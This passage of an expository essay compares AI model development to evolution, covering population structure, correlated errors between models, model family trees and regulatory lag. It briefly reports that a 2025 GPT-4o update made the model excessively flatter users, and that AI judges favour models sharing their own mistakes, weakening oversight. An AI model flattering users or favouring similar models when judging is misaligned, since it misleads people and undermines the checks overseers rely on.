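The most direct test is to repeat the history, as Blount and his colleagues did. AI developers can store a checkpoint as easily as biologists can freeze bacteria, and can copy it exactly. To test a trait, they could train several models from each of several starting points, changing only the random seed between repeats.

| Result of the repeats | Likely explanation |
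|---|---|
| The trait appears from every starting point | The task, data or training method favours it |
| It appears reliably from only one starting point | A founder effect or historical contingency |
| It appears in some repeats from the same starting point | Chance |

Engineers could separate the first two causes in the middle row by removing the trait from the founder and training again. The trait should come back if the founder's other features make it likely, but not if it was merely inherited. The reward-model experiment was a partial test of this kind, because only the base models differed.

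Repeated experiments that all start from transformers can't show whether transformers became dominant by accident. To test that, researchers would have to give rival designs the same computing budget and a similar amount of engineering work, ideally on chips that suit each design. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of a flagship model, and a design that performs worse at a small scale might still perform better at a large one.

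Nobody can rerun the market for open models to test for lock-in, but late arrivals offer some evidence, because strong lock-in should keep them out even when they are good. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, long after Llama and Qwen were established. After six months, the larger one had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model in its size class had at the same age. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models were getting more downloads per month than all the models Mistral had ever released combined. This shows that an early lead in open models is far from permanent, though it doesn't prove that gpt-oss was better, since OpenAI's fame surely helped.

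## Separate developers, shared data and uniform copies

An accidental trait in one company's models may stay there or spread through the industry, depending on how much the companies' models influence one another. Biologists study the same question in animals and plants that live in partly separate groups, such as lizards on neighbouring islands, and call this division population structure.

### Wright's island model

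Sewall Wright introduced the simplest model of population structure in 1931. In this model, a population consists of many islands with N members each. In every generation, a share m of each island's members are migrants from the other islands. Apart from this migration, each island drifts independently.

Suppose a population is divided among ten islands, and half the members on each island carry a variant that doesn't affect survival. If nobody migrates and no mutations occur, every island eventually ends up with only one version. The chance that all ten end up with the same version is 1 in 512, so the population as a whole will almost certainly keep both. An undivided population would eventually lose one of them. Division can also hinder useful mutations, because they can't leave their island without migrants, and selection is weaker on a small island.

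Wright measured division with FST, the share of total variation that lies between groups:

FST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two random members of the whole population carry different variants. H_S is the same chance for two members of one group, averaged over the groups. Suppose 80% of the members of one island carry a variant, and 20% do on another island of the same size. Two members of the same island differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, so H_S is 0.32. Half of all members carry the variant, so H_T is 0.5. FST is (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.5 = 0.36, which means 36% of the variation lies between the islands.

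Migration makes islands more alike. If members reproduce asexually, FST for a neutral trait settles at about 1 / (1 + 2Nm), where Nm is the number of migrants reaching each island per generation. One migrant every ten generations gives an FST of 0.83, one per generation gives 0.33, and ten per generation give 0.05. The number of migrants matters rather than their share of the population, as with Gilestro's real samples.

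### Variation within and between models

If each AI model is an island and its running copies are the members, H_S for weights is zero, because all copies of a model have the same weights. FST is therefore 1, its maximum.

Models with an FST of 1 can still be very similar. Two models whose weights differed in a single number would have an FST of 1, since all of the difference would lie between the models. Researchers have to compare models directly to find out how much they differ.

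Copies of one model can still differ in their instructions, memory and tools. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests comparing AI agents by this complete setup instead of by model alone. If operators told 80% of one model's copies and 20% of another's to write formally, FST for formality would be 0.36, as in the island example.

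How long these differences last depends on where people store them.

| Difference between copies | When it disappears | How it can be passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Usually when the session ends | Someone saves it, or the developer trains on it |
| Saved memory | When the user or operator deletes it | Later sessions load it |
| Instructions and tools | When the operator changes them | The operator gives them to new copies or to a different model |

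Saved instructions can outlive the model that first used them, so an operator's agents can form a lineage of their own. Agents don't seem to inherit much from talking to one another, though. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared 4,020 agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with 15,188 users of PTT, a Taiwanese online forum. On both sites, 47% of the variation in the meaning of posts was between accounts, and the rest was within accounts over time. But total variation was almost six times as large among the agents, and MoltBook's language in one period hardly predicted its language in the next. One would expect this if the agents' conversations had no lasting effect on the systems that produced them.

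Instructions also create variety only in what people specify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers using AI assistants still solved problems in varied ways, but converged on the same defaults, such as software libraries, when they left the choice to the model.

### What passes between developers

Models from different developers can resemble each other even if no developer copies another, because they learn from overlapping parts of the public web. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta used it for the first Llama in 2023. Developers now publish much less about their training data, so it is hard to tell how much the data for current flagship models overlap.

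More recent evidence about training on competitors' output comes from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had collected nearly 29 million more between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

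In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For example, it names GPT-4o as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3. If this is right, the Kimi line descends, through its training data, from models made by two American companies.

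These accusations come from a competitor and its government, and some details are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, months after R1 and V3. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation.

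The text may be a small fraction of a whole training set. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for the small Qwen3 model in Hintze's experiment. But the agencies say developers used the text to teach particular skills, such as reasoning and software engineering, and a small amount of well-chosen text may have a large effect on those skills. Chinese models also influence US ones, since many large US open models from 2026 are adaptations of Chinese models.

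Methods spread between developers through published papers and staff who change employers. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 in January 2025, and Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce it the same month. In July 2025, Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs. There is no good measure of how much developers learn from each other in these ways.

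None of these flows is much like migration in Wright's model, where migrants are a random sample from all the islands. Developers deliberately take what works, mostly from the leaders, so useful methods should spread much faster than his formula predicts. Arbitrary habits may spread too, if developers accidentally copy them along with the methods. The formula also gives the level that FST reaches after many generations, but frontier models have had very few.

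### Shared mistakes

Researchers often measure similarity by comparing models' mistakes, because two good models will both answer most questions correctly even if they have nothing else in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

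Random picking is a poor standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three wrong answers attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistakes, two independent models that are both wrong will give the same answer 54% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the standard of independence and on which models and questions researchers include.

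Tieman and Markou tried to correct for the fact that some wrong answers are more tempting than others in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. After this correction, shared errors were still more common than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. The correction may also remove some real similarity. If all 38 models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the correction would count it as a naturally tempting answer.

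More capable models seem to share more mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their mistakes evenly, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 83%, κ is about 0.5. Goel and colleagues used the probability each model gave to every option, to account for the models' confidence. They found that κ rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. However, their formula doesn't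 correct for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. If developers use AI judges to choose between candidate models, selection could make models more alike.

Sharing a developer is a poor predictor of whether two models will make the same errors. On the four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that it raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points, after accounting for accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the larger of two Qwen models made errors more similar to those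 of one of Google's Gemma models than to those of the smaller Qwen model.

The weights therefore fall into completely separate groups by company, but a model's mistakes depend little on which company built it. Either shared sources or independent convergence could explain this, as with the similarity of models' representations, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

### How many independent opinions?

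Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would give only 2.6. This number resembles an effective population size, but it measures shared errors instead of shared parents. Across three sets of questions, the models gave 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8.

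A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvote those that were right.

Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

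### Open-ended answers

Models can also give similar answers to questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. On a measure of similarity in meaning, answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Sometimes the wording matched too, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a phone case.

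For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request naturally share a topic and vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas for the same request, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that score two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

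One of the original study's main examples was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, about 80% of answers compared time to a river. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Part of the uniformity therefore seems to come from models' default behavior rather than from limits on what they can produce.

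Models also differ from one another in stable ways. *Machine individuality* (2026) analysed millions of ratings by models of words for qualities such as morality and concreteness. The ratings broadly agreed, but each model also had consistent quirks that made it recognisable.

### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed more than 15% of the US corn crop. To make hybrid seed, companies grow two varieties side by side and stop one from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by removing its pollen-producing tassels. Plants with a trait called Texas cytoplasm produce no working pollen, which made this work unnecessary. By 1970, about 85% of US corn carried the trait.

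The trait is in the mitochondria, which a plant inherits from its mother. Breeders had put the same mitochondria into many hybrids whose other genes differed, and a new strain of the fungus made a toxin that damaged those mitochondria. Neither the enormous number of plants nor most of the variety in their other genes protected them. AI models from different companies could have the same problem if they share a faulty component or data source.

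Each grower had a good reason to choose the cheaper seed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that the same problem can arise with algorithms. A shared algorithm may look best to each company that uses it but make society worse off, because all the companies then make the same mistakes.

Uniformity doesn't necessarily increase the average risk. Suppose ten models have equal numbers of users and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault. The average user faces a 5% risk whether or not the faults are related. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten models have one is about one in 10 trillion, but if they all come from one shared component, it is 5%. This difference matters most when people could cope with one model's failure by switching to another.

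In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on the comparison with farming. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that one shared algorithm could reject the same person everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% under random, independent rankings. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed. The runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. They are more concerned about the loss of independent judgements, although a single system that combined several algorithms might preserve these.

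### Testing and correcting identical copies

Uniformity also makes faults easier to find and fix. Engineers who run a safety test on one copy of a model learn something about every other copy with the same weights. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to trace and remove if all the decisions come from one algorithm.

The company can then replace every copy on its own servers, whereas corn growers had to wait for new seed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The case also shows the danger of uniform copies, because a single update had spread the fault.

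Test results from one copy apply less reliably to another when the copies have different instructions or tools. Even the same system may answer inconsistently. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, and some gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Developers also can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

A test that exposes a fault in one company's model is worth running on its competitors' models, because they may share the fault. On one hip X-ray in ClinEdge, for example, all seven systems missed the same second fracture. Each company still has to correct the fault in its own model.

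## Family trees of models and of cultural artefacts

A family tree could help explain why AI models share mistakes. Biologists infer such trees from how much living species differ, because most of the ancestors are extinct. Linguists and archaeologists have adopted these methods, and AI researchers are now trying them on models.

### From differences to a tree

Suppose a researcher starts by choosing eleven yes-or-no traits to compare four musical instruments, A, B, C and D. One trait separates A and B from C and D. Of the other ten, one is unique to A, four to B, one to C and four to D.

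The next step is to count the differences between each pair.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | | 6 | 9 |
| C | | | 5 |

A and C are the most similar pair, but only because neither has changed much. The only trait that two instruments share groups A with B, so a method that grouped the most similar pair would get the tree wrong.

Neighbour-joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, corrects for how far each item is from all the others. For n items, it calculates

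Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where d(i, j) is the distance between two items and R(i) is the sum of item i's distances to all the others. It then joins the pair with the lowest Q. Here R is 14 for A and C, and 20 for B and D. Q is therefore 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24 for A and B, but only −22 for A and C. C and D also score −24 and the remaining pairs score −22, so the method joins A with B, which leaves C with D.

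The length of A's branch is

d(A, B) / 2 + (R(A) − R(B)) / (2(n − 2)) = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

which leaves 4 for B. The point where they join then replaces A and B in the table. Its distance is (3 + 6 − 5) / 2 = 2 from C and (6 + 9 − 5) / 2 = 5 from D. Only one tree can connect three points, and the remaining branches have lengths of 1 for C, 4 for D and 1 for the branch in the middle. These match the numbers of traits exactly. With more items, the method repeats the joining step until three points are left.

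A neighbour-joining tree has no root, so it groups instruments A and B without showing which is older. Researchers can root it by adding a distant relative, or by placing the root halfway along the longest path, which assumes that both sides changed at about the same speed. Neighbour-joining produces a tree from any table of distances, even if the items have no tree-like history.

### Languages, cornets and programming languages

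Linguists usually build trees from basic vocabulary, such as the words for "hand" and "bird". Two languages share a trait if their words for the same thing descend from one older word. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree of 400 Austronesian languages from Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The tree comes from a Bayesian method, which produces many possible trees and a probability for each. Only 25 of the languages seemed out of place compared with the groups linguists had worked out by traditional methods. The tree also fits archaeological and genetic evidence that the speakers' ancestors spread from Taiwan, starting about 5,000 years ago.

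The grammar of these languages fits the tree less well than their vocabulary does. Grammar has changed faster on average, and its features often conflict with one another, probably because neighbouring peoples borrowed them from each other.

Manufactured objects can be even harder to fit into a tree. Niles Eldredge, a palaeontologist who collects cornets (brass instruments similar to trumpets), first drew a tree of 36 cornets using 17 traits. It looked more like a bush, because new features appeared in many lineages in quick succession. In 2007, he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets. According to *Cornets* (2013), a blog post, they analysed the same data in three ways: by neighbour-joining, by searching for the trees that needed the fewest changes, and with a program that adds links between branches. They drew the extra links on the neighbour-joining tree, but kept only those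 that at least one trait supported in one of the trees with the fewest changes. *Cornets* doubts that anyone else could repeat this procedure.

A tree fits the recorded history of cornets badly because makers copied features between lineages and revived old designs. In about 1855, the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell from the right of the valves to the left. British makers quickly copied him, and some makers then moved the bell on cheaper models that still had an older type of valve, which gave an old lineage a feature from a newer one. The deeply curved "shepherd's crook" cornet nearly disappeared around 1900, but makers have since revived it.

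Programming languages have similar histories, and their designers often record where the ideas came from. C++ took most of its syntax from C and its classes from Simula. Lambda expressions, which define functions without naming them, were in Lisp by about 1960 and were added to Java in 2014. In 2015, Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé reconstructed networks of influence among programming languages and found bursts of new languages, many of which combined features from different branches.

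### Does borrowing make trees misleading?

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in 1948 that the branches of culture keep growing back together. If he was right, a family tree could badly misrepresent where a culture came from.

A little borrowing is enough to make the tree of four instruments wrong. Suppose the maker of B copies two of D's four distinctive traits. B now differs from D by 7 instead of 9, from A by 7 instead of 5, and from C by 8 instead of 6. Neighbour-joining then groups B with D and A with C, and the resulting tree shows no obvious sign of the error.

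The example is fragile because only one trait supported the correct grouping. Larger data sets are more robust. Evans and colleagues describe simulations in which researchers took two known language trees, added borrowing and tried to recover the originals. The recovered trees were very similar to the true ones when languages borrowed about 15% of their traits every 1,000 years. Borrowing distorted the trees more when branches were short or when a few lineages did most of the borrowing. Both conditions seem likely at the AI frontier, where models are only months apart and most developers learn from the same few leaders.

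Biologists measure how well a tree fits the data with the retention index:

RI = (G − S) / (G − M)

S is the number of changes the tree requires, M is the smallest number any tree could require, and G is the number required if all the items are equally related. An index of 1 means that no trait had to evolve twice or reverse.

After B's borrowing, three traits are each shared by exactly two instruments: the original one that links A with B, and the two that B copied from D. Each trait needs one change if the tree puts that pair together and two if it doesn't, so M is 3 and G is 6. (Traits found in only one instrument cancel out.) The wrong tree fits better than the correct one, because it needs four changes and has an index of 0.67, while the correct tree needs five and has an index of 0.33.

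In *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006) used this index to test whether culture is less tree-like than biology. They found the best tree for each of 21 biological and 21 cultural data sets. The cultural sets included pottery, carpets, funeral customs and early Christian beliefs. The first two rows of the table give their main result, and the last two divide their biological data by type.

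| Data sets | Mean RI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 21 cultural | 0.59 | 0.42–0.78 |
| 21 biological | 0.61 | 0.35–0.94 |
| 10 of these, from DNA | 0.51 | 0.35–0.94 |
| 11 of these, from anatomy or behaviour | 0.69 | 0.38–0.94 |

The difference between culture and biology was not statistically significant (p = 0.90). Collard and colleagues concluded that borrowing hasn't always dominated cultural evolution and researchers should test each case instead of assuming an answer.

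This is good evidence against the strongest version of Kroeber's view, but the close match depends partly on the mix of biological data. DNA has only four letters, so the same change often happens twice by chance, which lowers the index. Culture looks somewhat less tree-like when compared with data on anatomy and behaviour alone, which are probably more similar to the traits anthropologists record.

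The index also detects borrowing poorly. Californian baskets scored 0.71, one of the highest cultural results, although an earlier study had found that they resembled the baskets of nearby peoples more than those of peoples with related languages. Turkmen carpets scored only 0.44, although their designs seem to have passed mainly from parent groups to daughter groups. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists several other reasons why a trait may not fit a tree, including independent invention, a return to an older form and mistakes in recording the data.

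Traits can mislead even when no borrowing has occurred. The Spanish and Swedish words for "sun" are both *sol*, so a tree based on this word alone would group Swedish with Spanish instead of English. Evans and colleagues explain that the ancestor of Swedish and English probably had two words for the sun, and each language kept a different one. Genes can mislead in the same way. About 30% of the human genome supports a different tree from the accepted one for humans, chimpanzees and gorillas.

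*On the shape and fabric of human history* proposes that being tree-like is a matter of degree, which would make much of the dispute easier to settle. A language's vocabulary and grammar, for example, can have different histories. Researchers can also use networks in which an item has two parents, but Evans and colleagues report that comparing all possible networks is practical for only about five to ten items.

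### Trees built from models' answers

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applied neighbour-joining to language models. It treated each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as an allele, a variant of that gene. A model then resembles a population, because it produces tokens with different probabilities, as a population carries alleles at different frequencies.

They took passages from maths and coding tests and cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters. They then had each model continue 128 of these passages 32 times. The similarity between two models is

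S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

and the distance between them is

D = −ln S

Here P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's answers to prompt g that begin with token a, and each sum covers all prompts and tokens. Suppose one model continues a single prompt with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while another uses each word half the time. S is 0.5 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or 0.86, and D is 0.15. Identical models have a distance of zero. For models that divide text into different tokens, Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of the answers.

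The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones, up to the GPT-4 era. The researchers first tested the method on five models from the Mistral family whose ancestry the developers had published. The maths prompts produced the correct tree, while the tree from the coding prompts had the correct branches but the root in the wrong place.

In the larger trees, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, but Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 models were mixed together. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of the Common Crawl web archive. The method seems to have detected shared training data in models whose weights had no common ancestor.

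A biological tree puts every species at the tip of a branch, because common ancestors are normally extinct. Mistral 7B was in the sample along with its descendants, so the method drew it as their relative instead of their ancestor.

Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict models' scores on six benchmarks. To make the test harder, they predicted each family's scores using only data from other families. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variation. Predicting scores this way could save developers a lot of testing. But if the distances partly reflect ability, two unrelated models may appear close together on the family tree because both are good at maths.

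In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of whole answers instead of their first few characters. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 open models from 153 organisations. Another AI model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. They joined each model's 600 lists end to end, then multiplied the result by a fixed table of random numbers to get a much shorter list, which they call the model's DNA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this kind of random shortening usually preserves the distances between lists fairly well.

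Their definition of DNA requires that, for any two models,

c₁ d ≤ |τ₁ − τ₂| ≤ c₂ d

where d measures how differently the models behave, τ₁ and τ₂ are their DNA, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Models with similar DNA must therefore behave similarly. They need not be related, though, because unrelated models can also behave alike.

To find out how well DNA identifies relatives in practice, Wu and colleagues collected 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

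| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Assume models from the same organisation are related | 59% | 0.61 |
| PhyloLM | 74% | 0.79 |
| LLM DNA | 92–93% | 0.98–0.99 |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random related pair of models above a random unrelated pair. LLM DNA scored very well, but each test used only about 33 pairs, and two models chosen at random usually have little in common. Telling a model's parent from its sibling would be much harder and would matter more for drawing a correct tree.

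The method also gave plausible answers where the records were incomplete. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 had named Llama as the base model but not the version. Vicuna's DNA was closest to that of the original Llama models, and Orca 2's was closest to that of the versions trained for chat.

Some models have two parents, and their DNA may reveal only one. DeepSeek made several small models by fine-tuning Qwen on text from its own R1 model, so they descend from Qwen through their weights and from R1 through their training data. Their DNA places them near Qwen, and a family tree can show only one of the two parents.

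Wu and colleagues then built a tree of model families by neighbour-joining and placed the root halfway along the longest path. They did not use release dates, but the tree roughly followed the order in which the families appeared between 2023 and 2025. Qwen and Gemma had longer branches than Llama, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as faster evolution.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on that interpretation. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on different numbers of maths examples and measured how far its DNA moved. Ten examples moved it by 0.69, and 10,000 by only 0.80. A long branch can therefore result from a small amount of training that happens to change a model's style, so its length is a poor guide to how many years or generations have passed.

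### Inherited labels on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers record which model they started from, so Laufer and colleagues could study descent without having to infer the family tree. They examined 1.86 million models to see how traits change from parent to child, treating the models' metadata, rather than their weights, as the "genes".

Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models are more similar to each other than to their parent. Random mutation should produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child still shares eight traits with the parent but usually only six or seven with its sibling. Siblings can be more similar to each other when they change in the same way. If two children make the same three changes and each makes one more of its own, each shares six traits with the parent and eight with its sibling.

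Many of the changes went in a consistent direction. The licence changed in about 15% of the recorded parent–child pairs, and 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from the restrictive licences of models such as Llama and Gemma towards more permissive ones. Some of the new licences may have broken the terms of the old ones. Developers also listed fewer languages for the child than for the parent, and increasingly listed only English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues call these trends drift, though not in the genetic sense.

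Software may explain part of the resemblance between sibling models. If two developers use the same fine-tuning program, it may add the same labels to their models, even when the models behave very differently. Similarly, a model whose labels no longer include French may still produce good French.

The study also can't measure how tree-like the models' history is, because Laufer and colleagues left out merged models, which have several parents, so that the remaining links would form trees. Merges were rare, but developers may also fail to record a parent, and they usually list different sizes of the same model as separate base models.

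### Genetic or cultural descent

Fine-tuned models fit the genetic comparison well. Each starts as an exact copy of its parent's weights, and most have only one parent. Some lines on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. A tree of these models helps trace security flaws and licence violations, which could pass from a base model to all its descendants. Researchers can often check such a tree against the models' weights, whereas linguists have no complete copy of an extinct ancestral language.

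New flagship models are more like cornets, because engineers change them deliberately and can combine one company's architecture with another's training method and text from several older models. Engineers can also revive abandoned ideas. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, dates from 1991 but became common in large language models only in the 2020s. Just as a new cornet contains no metal from the old one, a flagship that starts from random weights inherits none of its predecessor's weights.

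The cultural model therefore fits frontier models better, although each flagship also starts a small genetic tree as people fine-tune it. Even among flagships, some inheritance is more exact than the word "cultural" suggests, because a company can reuse a training program or data set unchanged, while a cornet maker could not copy a rival's instrument exactly.

The choice of evolutionary model affects predictions of how quickly improvements accumulate. In a population that only branches, useful changes that arise in two different lineages can't be combined unless one lineage produces the other's change independently. An AI developer can borrow from another lineage and put both changes into its next model. An evolutionary model that leaves out borrowing would therefore underestimate how quickly frontier AI can improve, especially when developers publish their methods.

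Drawing separate trees for weights, data and design would avoid some of the confusion, much as linguists study vocabulary and grammar separately. The tree for weights might need almost no links between branches, while the tree for design would need many. PhyloLM and LLM DNA can't separate the three, because a model's answers reflect all of them.

### What closed models hide

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights or training data, so they have to infer its ancestry from its answers. These can be hard to compare because most chat services add hidden text to a user's prompt, so two models may not be responding to the same "gene". Of the 45 closed models that Yax and colleagues studied, only 14 would continue a passage without such additions. Wu and colleagues' method should work on any model that answers prompts, but they tested it only on open models.

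Similar answers also don't show which model learned from another. In the PhyloLM tree, several OpenAI models appeared close to a fine-tuned version of Qwen. The Qwen model can't have descended from OpenAI's private weights, but it may have learned from text that OpenAI's models wrote. Both could also have learned from the same websites. Similarly, a resemblance between Kimi K3 and Claude would be consistent with the US agencies' claim that Kimi K3 learned from Claude, but wouldn't prove it.

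A tree could in principle help clarify the uncertain ancestry of OpenAI's recent models. If GPT-5.1 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came from GPT-5.1, the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 should be about the sum of the other two distances. If both newer models came directly from GPT-5, the longest distance should be between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

This test works only if distances add up along the branches. They clearly didn't in the Llama 3 experiment, where the first ten examples produced most of the effect. The test also couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 from random weights on text from GPT-5.1, which might make the two look like parent and child. Only OpenAI's unpublished training records would settle the question.

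## The lag of human selectors and institutions

Outsiders learn about a closed model mainly by testing it, and by the time they finish, the company may have released another one. In biology, the population usually lags behind its environment. Suppose the climate gets steadily drier, so that the best beak depth for a finch rises by 0.1 mm per generation. If selection closes a tenth of the gap between the average and best depths each generation, the gap grows to 1 mm, where selection closes 0.1 mm per generation and so matches the rise. The average beak then stays 1 mm behind for as long as the climate keeps changing at this rate.

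John Maynard Smith called the fitness that a population loses in this way its lag load. According to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, the load is roughly proportional to the square of the rate of change. If the climate changed twice as fast, the finches would be 2 mm behind and would lose about four times as much fitness. Above a critical rate, even the better-adapted members leave too few offspring, and the population dies out. Weak selection can make this more likely, because the population has to fall further behind before selection is strong enough for it to keep up.

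With frontier AI, the models change quickly and the people who select them may fall behind. A simple measure is

lag in generations = response time / generation time

If a government takes two years to make a rule and companies release a new model every four months, they release six generations of models in that time. At the current average of about 70 days between flagship releases, they release more than ten.

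The comparison with biology isn't exact. Finches with beaks poorly suited to their food leave fewer offspring, so the population shifts towards the new optimum. But a regulator that falls behind can carry on for years while other people suffer the consequences.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have long had to choose between selecting quickly and selecting well. They calculate the trade-off with the breeder's equation:

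R = i × r × σ / L

R is the genetic gain per year. Selection intensity, i, measures how strictly the breeder selects parents. Choosing the top 10% of animals gives an i of 1.76, and choosing the top 1% gives 2.67. Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the animals' estimated and true genetic merit. The spread of genetic merit in the population is σ, and L is the generation interval, the breeders' term for generation time. Halving the interval doubles the yearly gain if everything else stays the same, but if accuracy also halves, the yearly gain stays the same.

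*The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* compares two ways of choosing dairy bulls. Breeders can wait six years to see how much milk a bull's daughters produce, which gives an accuracy of 0.85, or they can test the bull's DNA at birth, which gives an accuracy of 0.65 and a generation interval of 2.5 years. With the same selection intensity and genetic spread, yearly gain is proportional to 0.85 / 6, or 0.14, for the first method and 0.65 / 2.5, or 0.26, for the second. The DNA test would give faster gain unless its accuracy fell below about 0.35.

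Shorter generations can also reduce selection intensity. Breeders who use younger parents need more of each year's newborns as replacements, so they can't select as strictly (University of Washington lecture notes, 2023).

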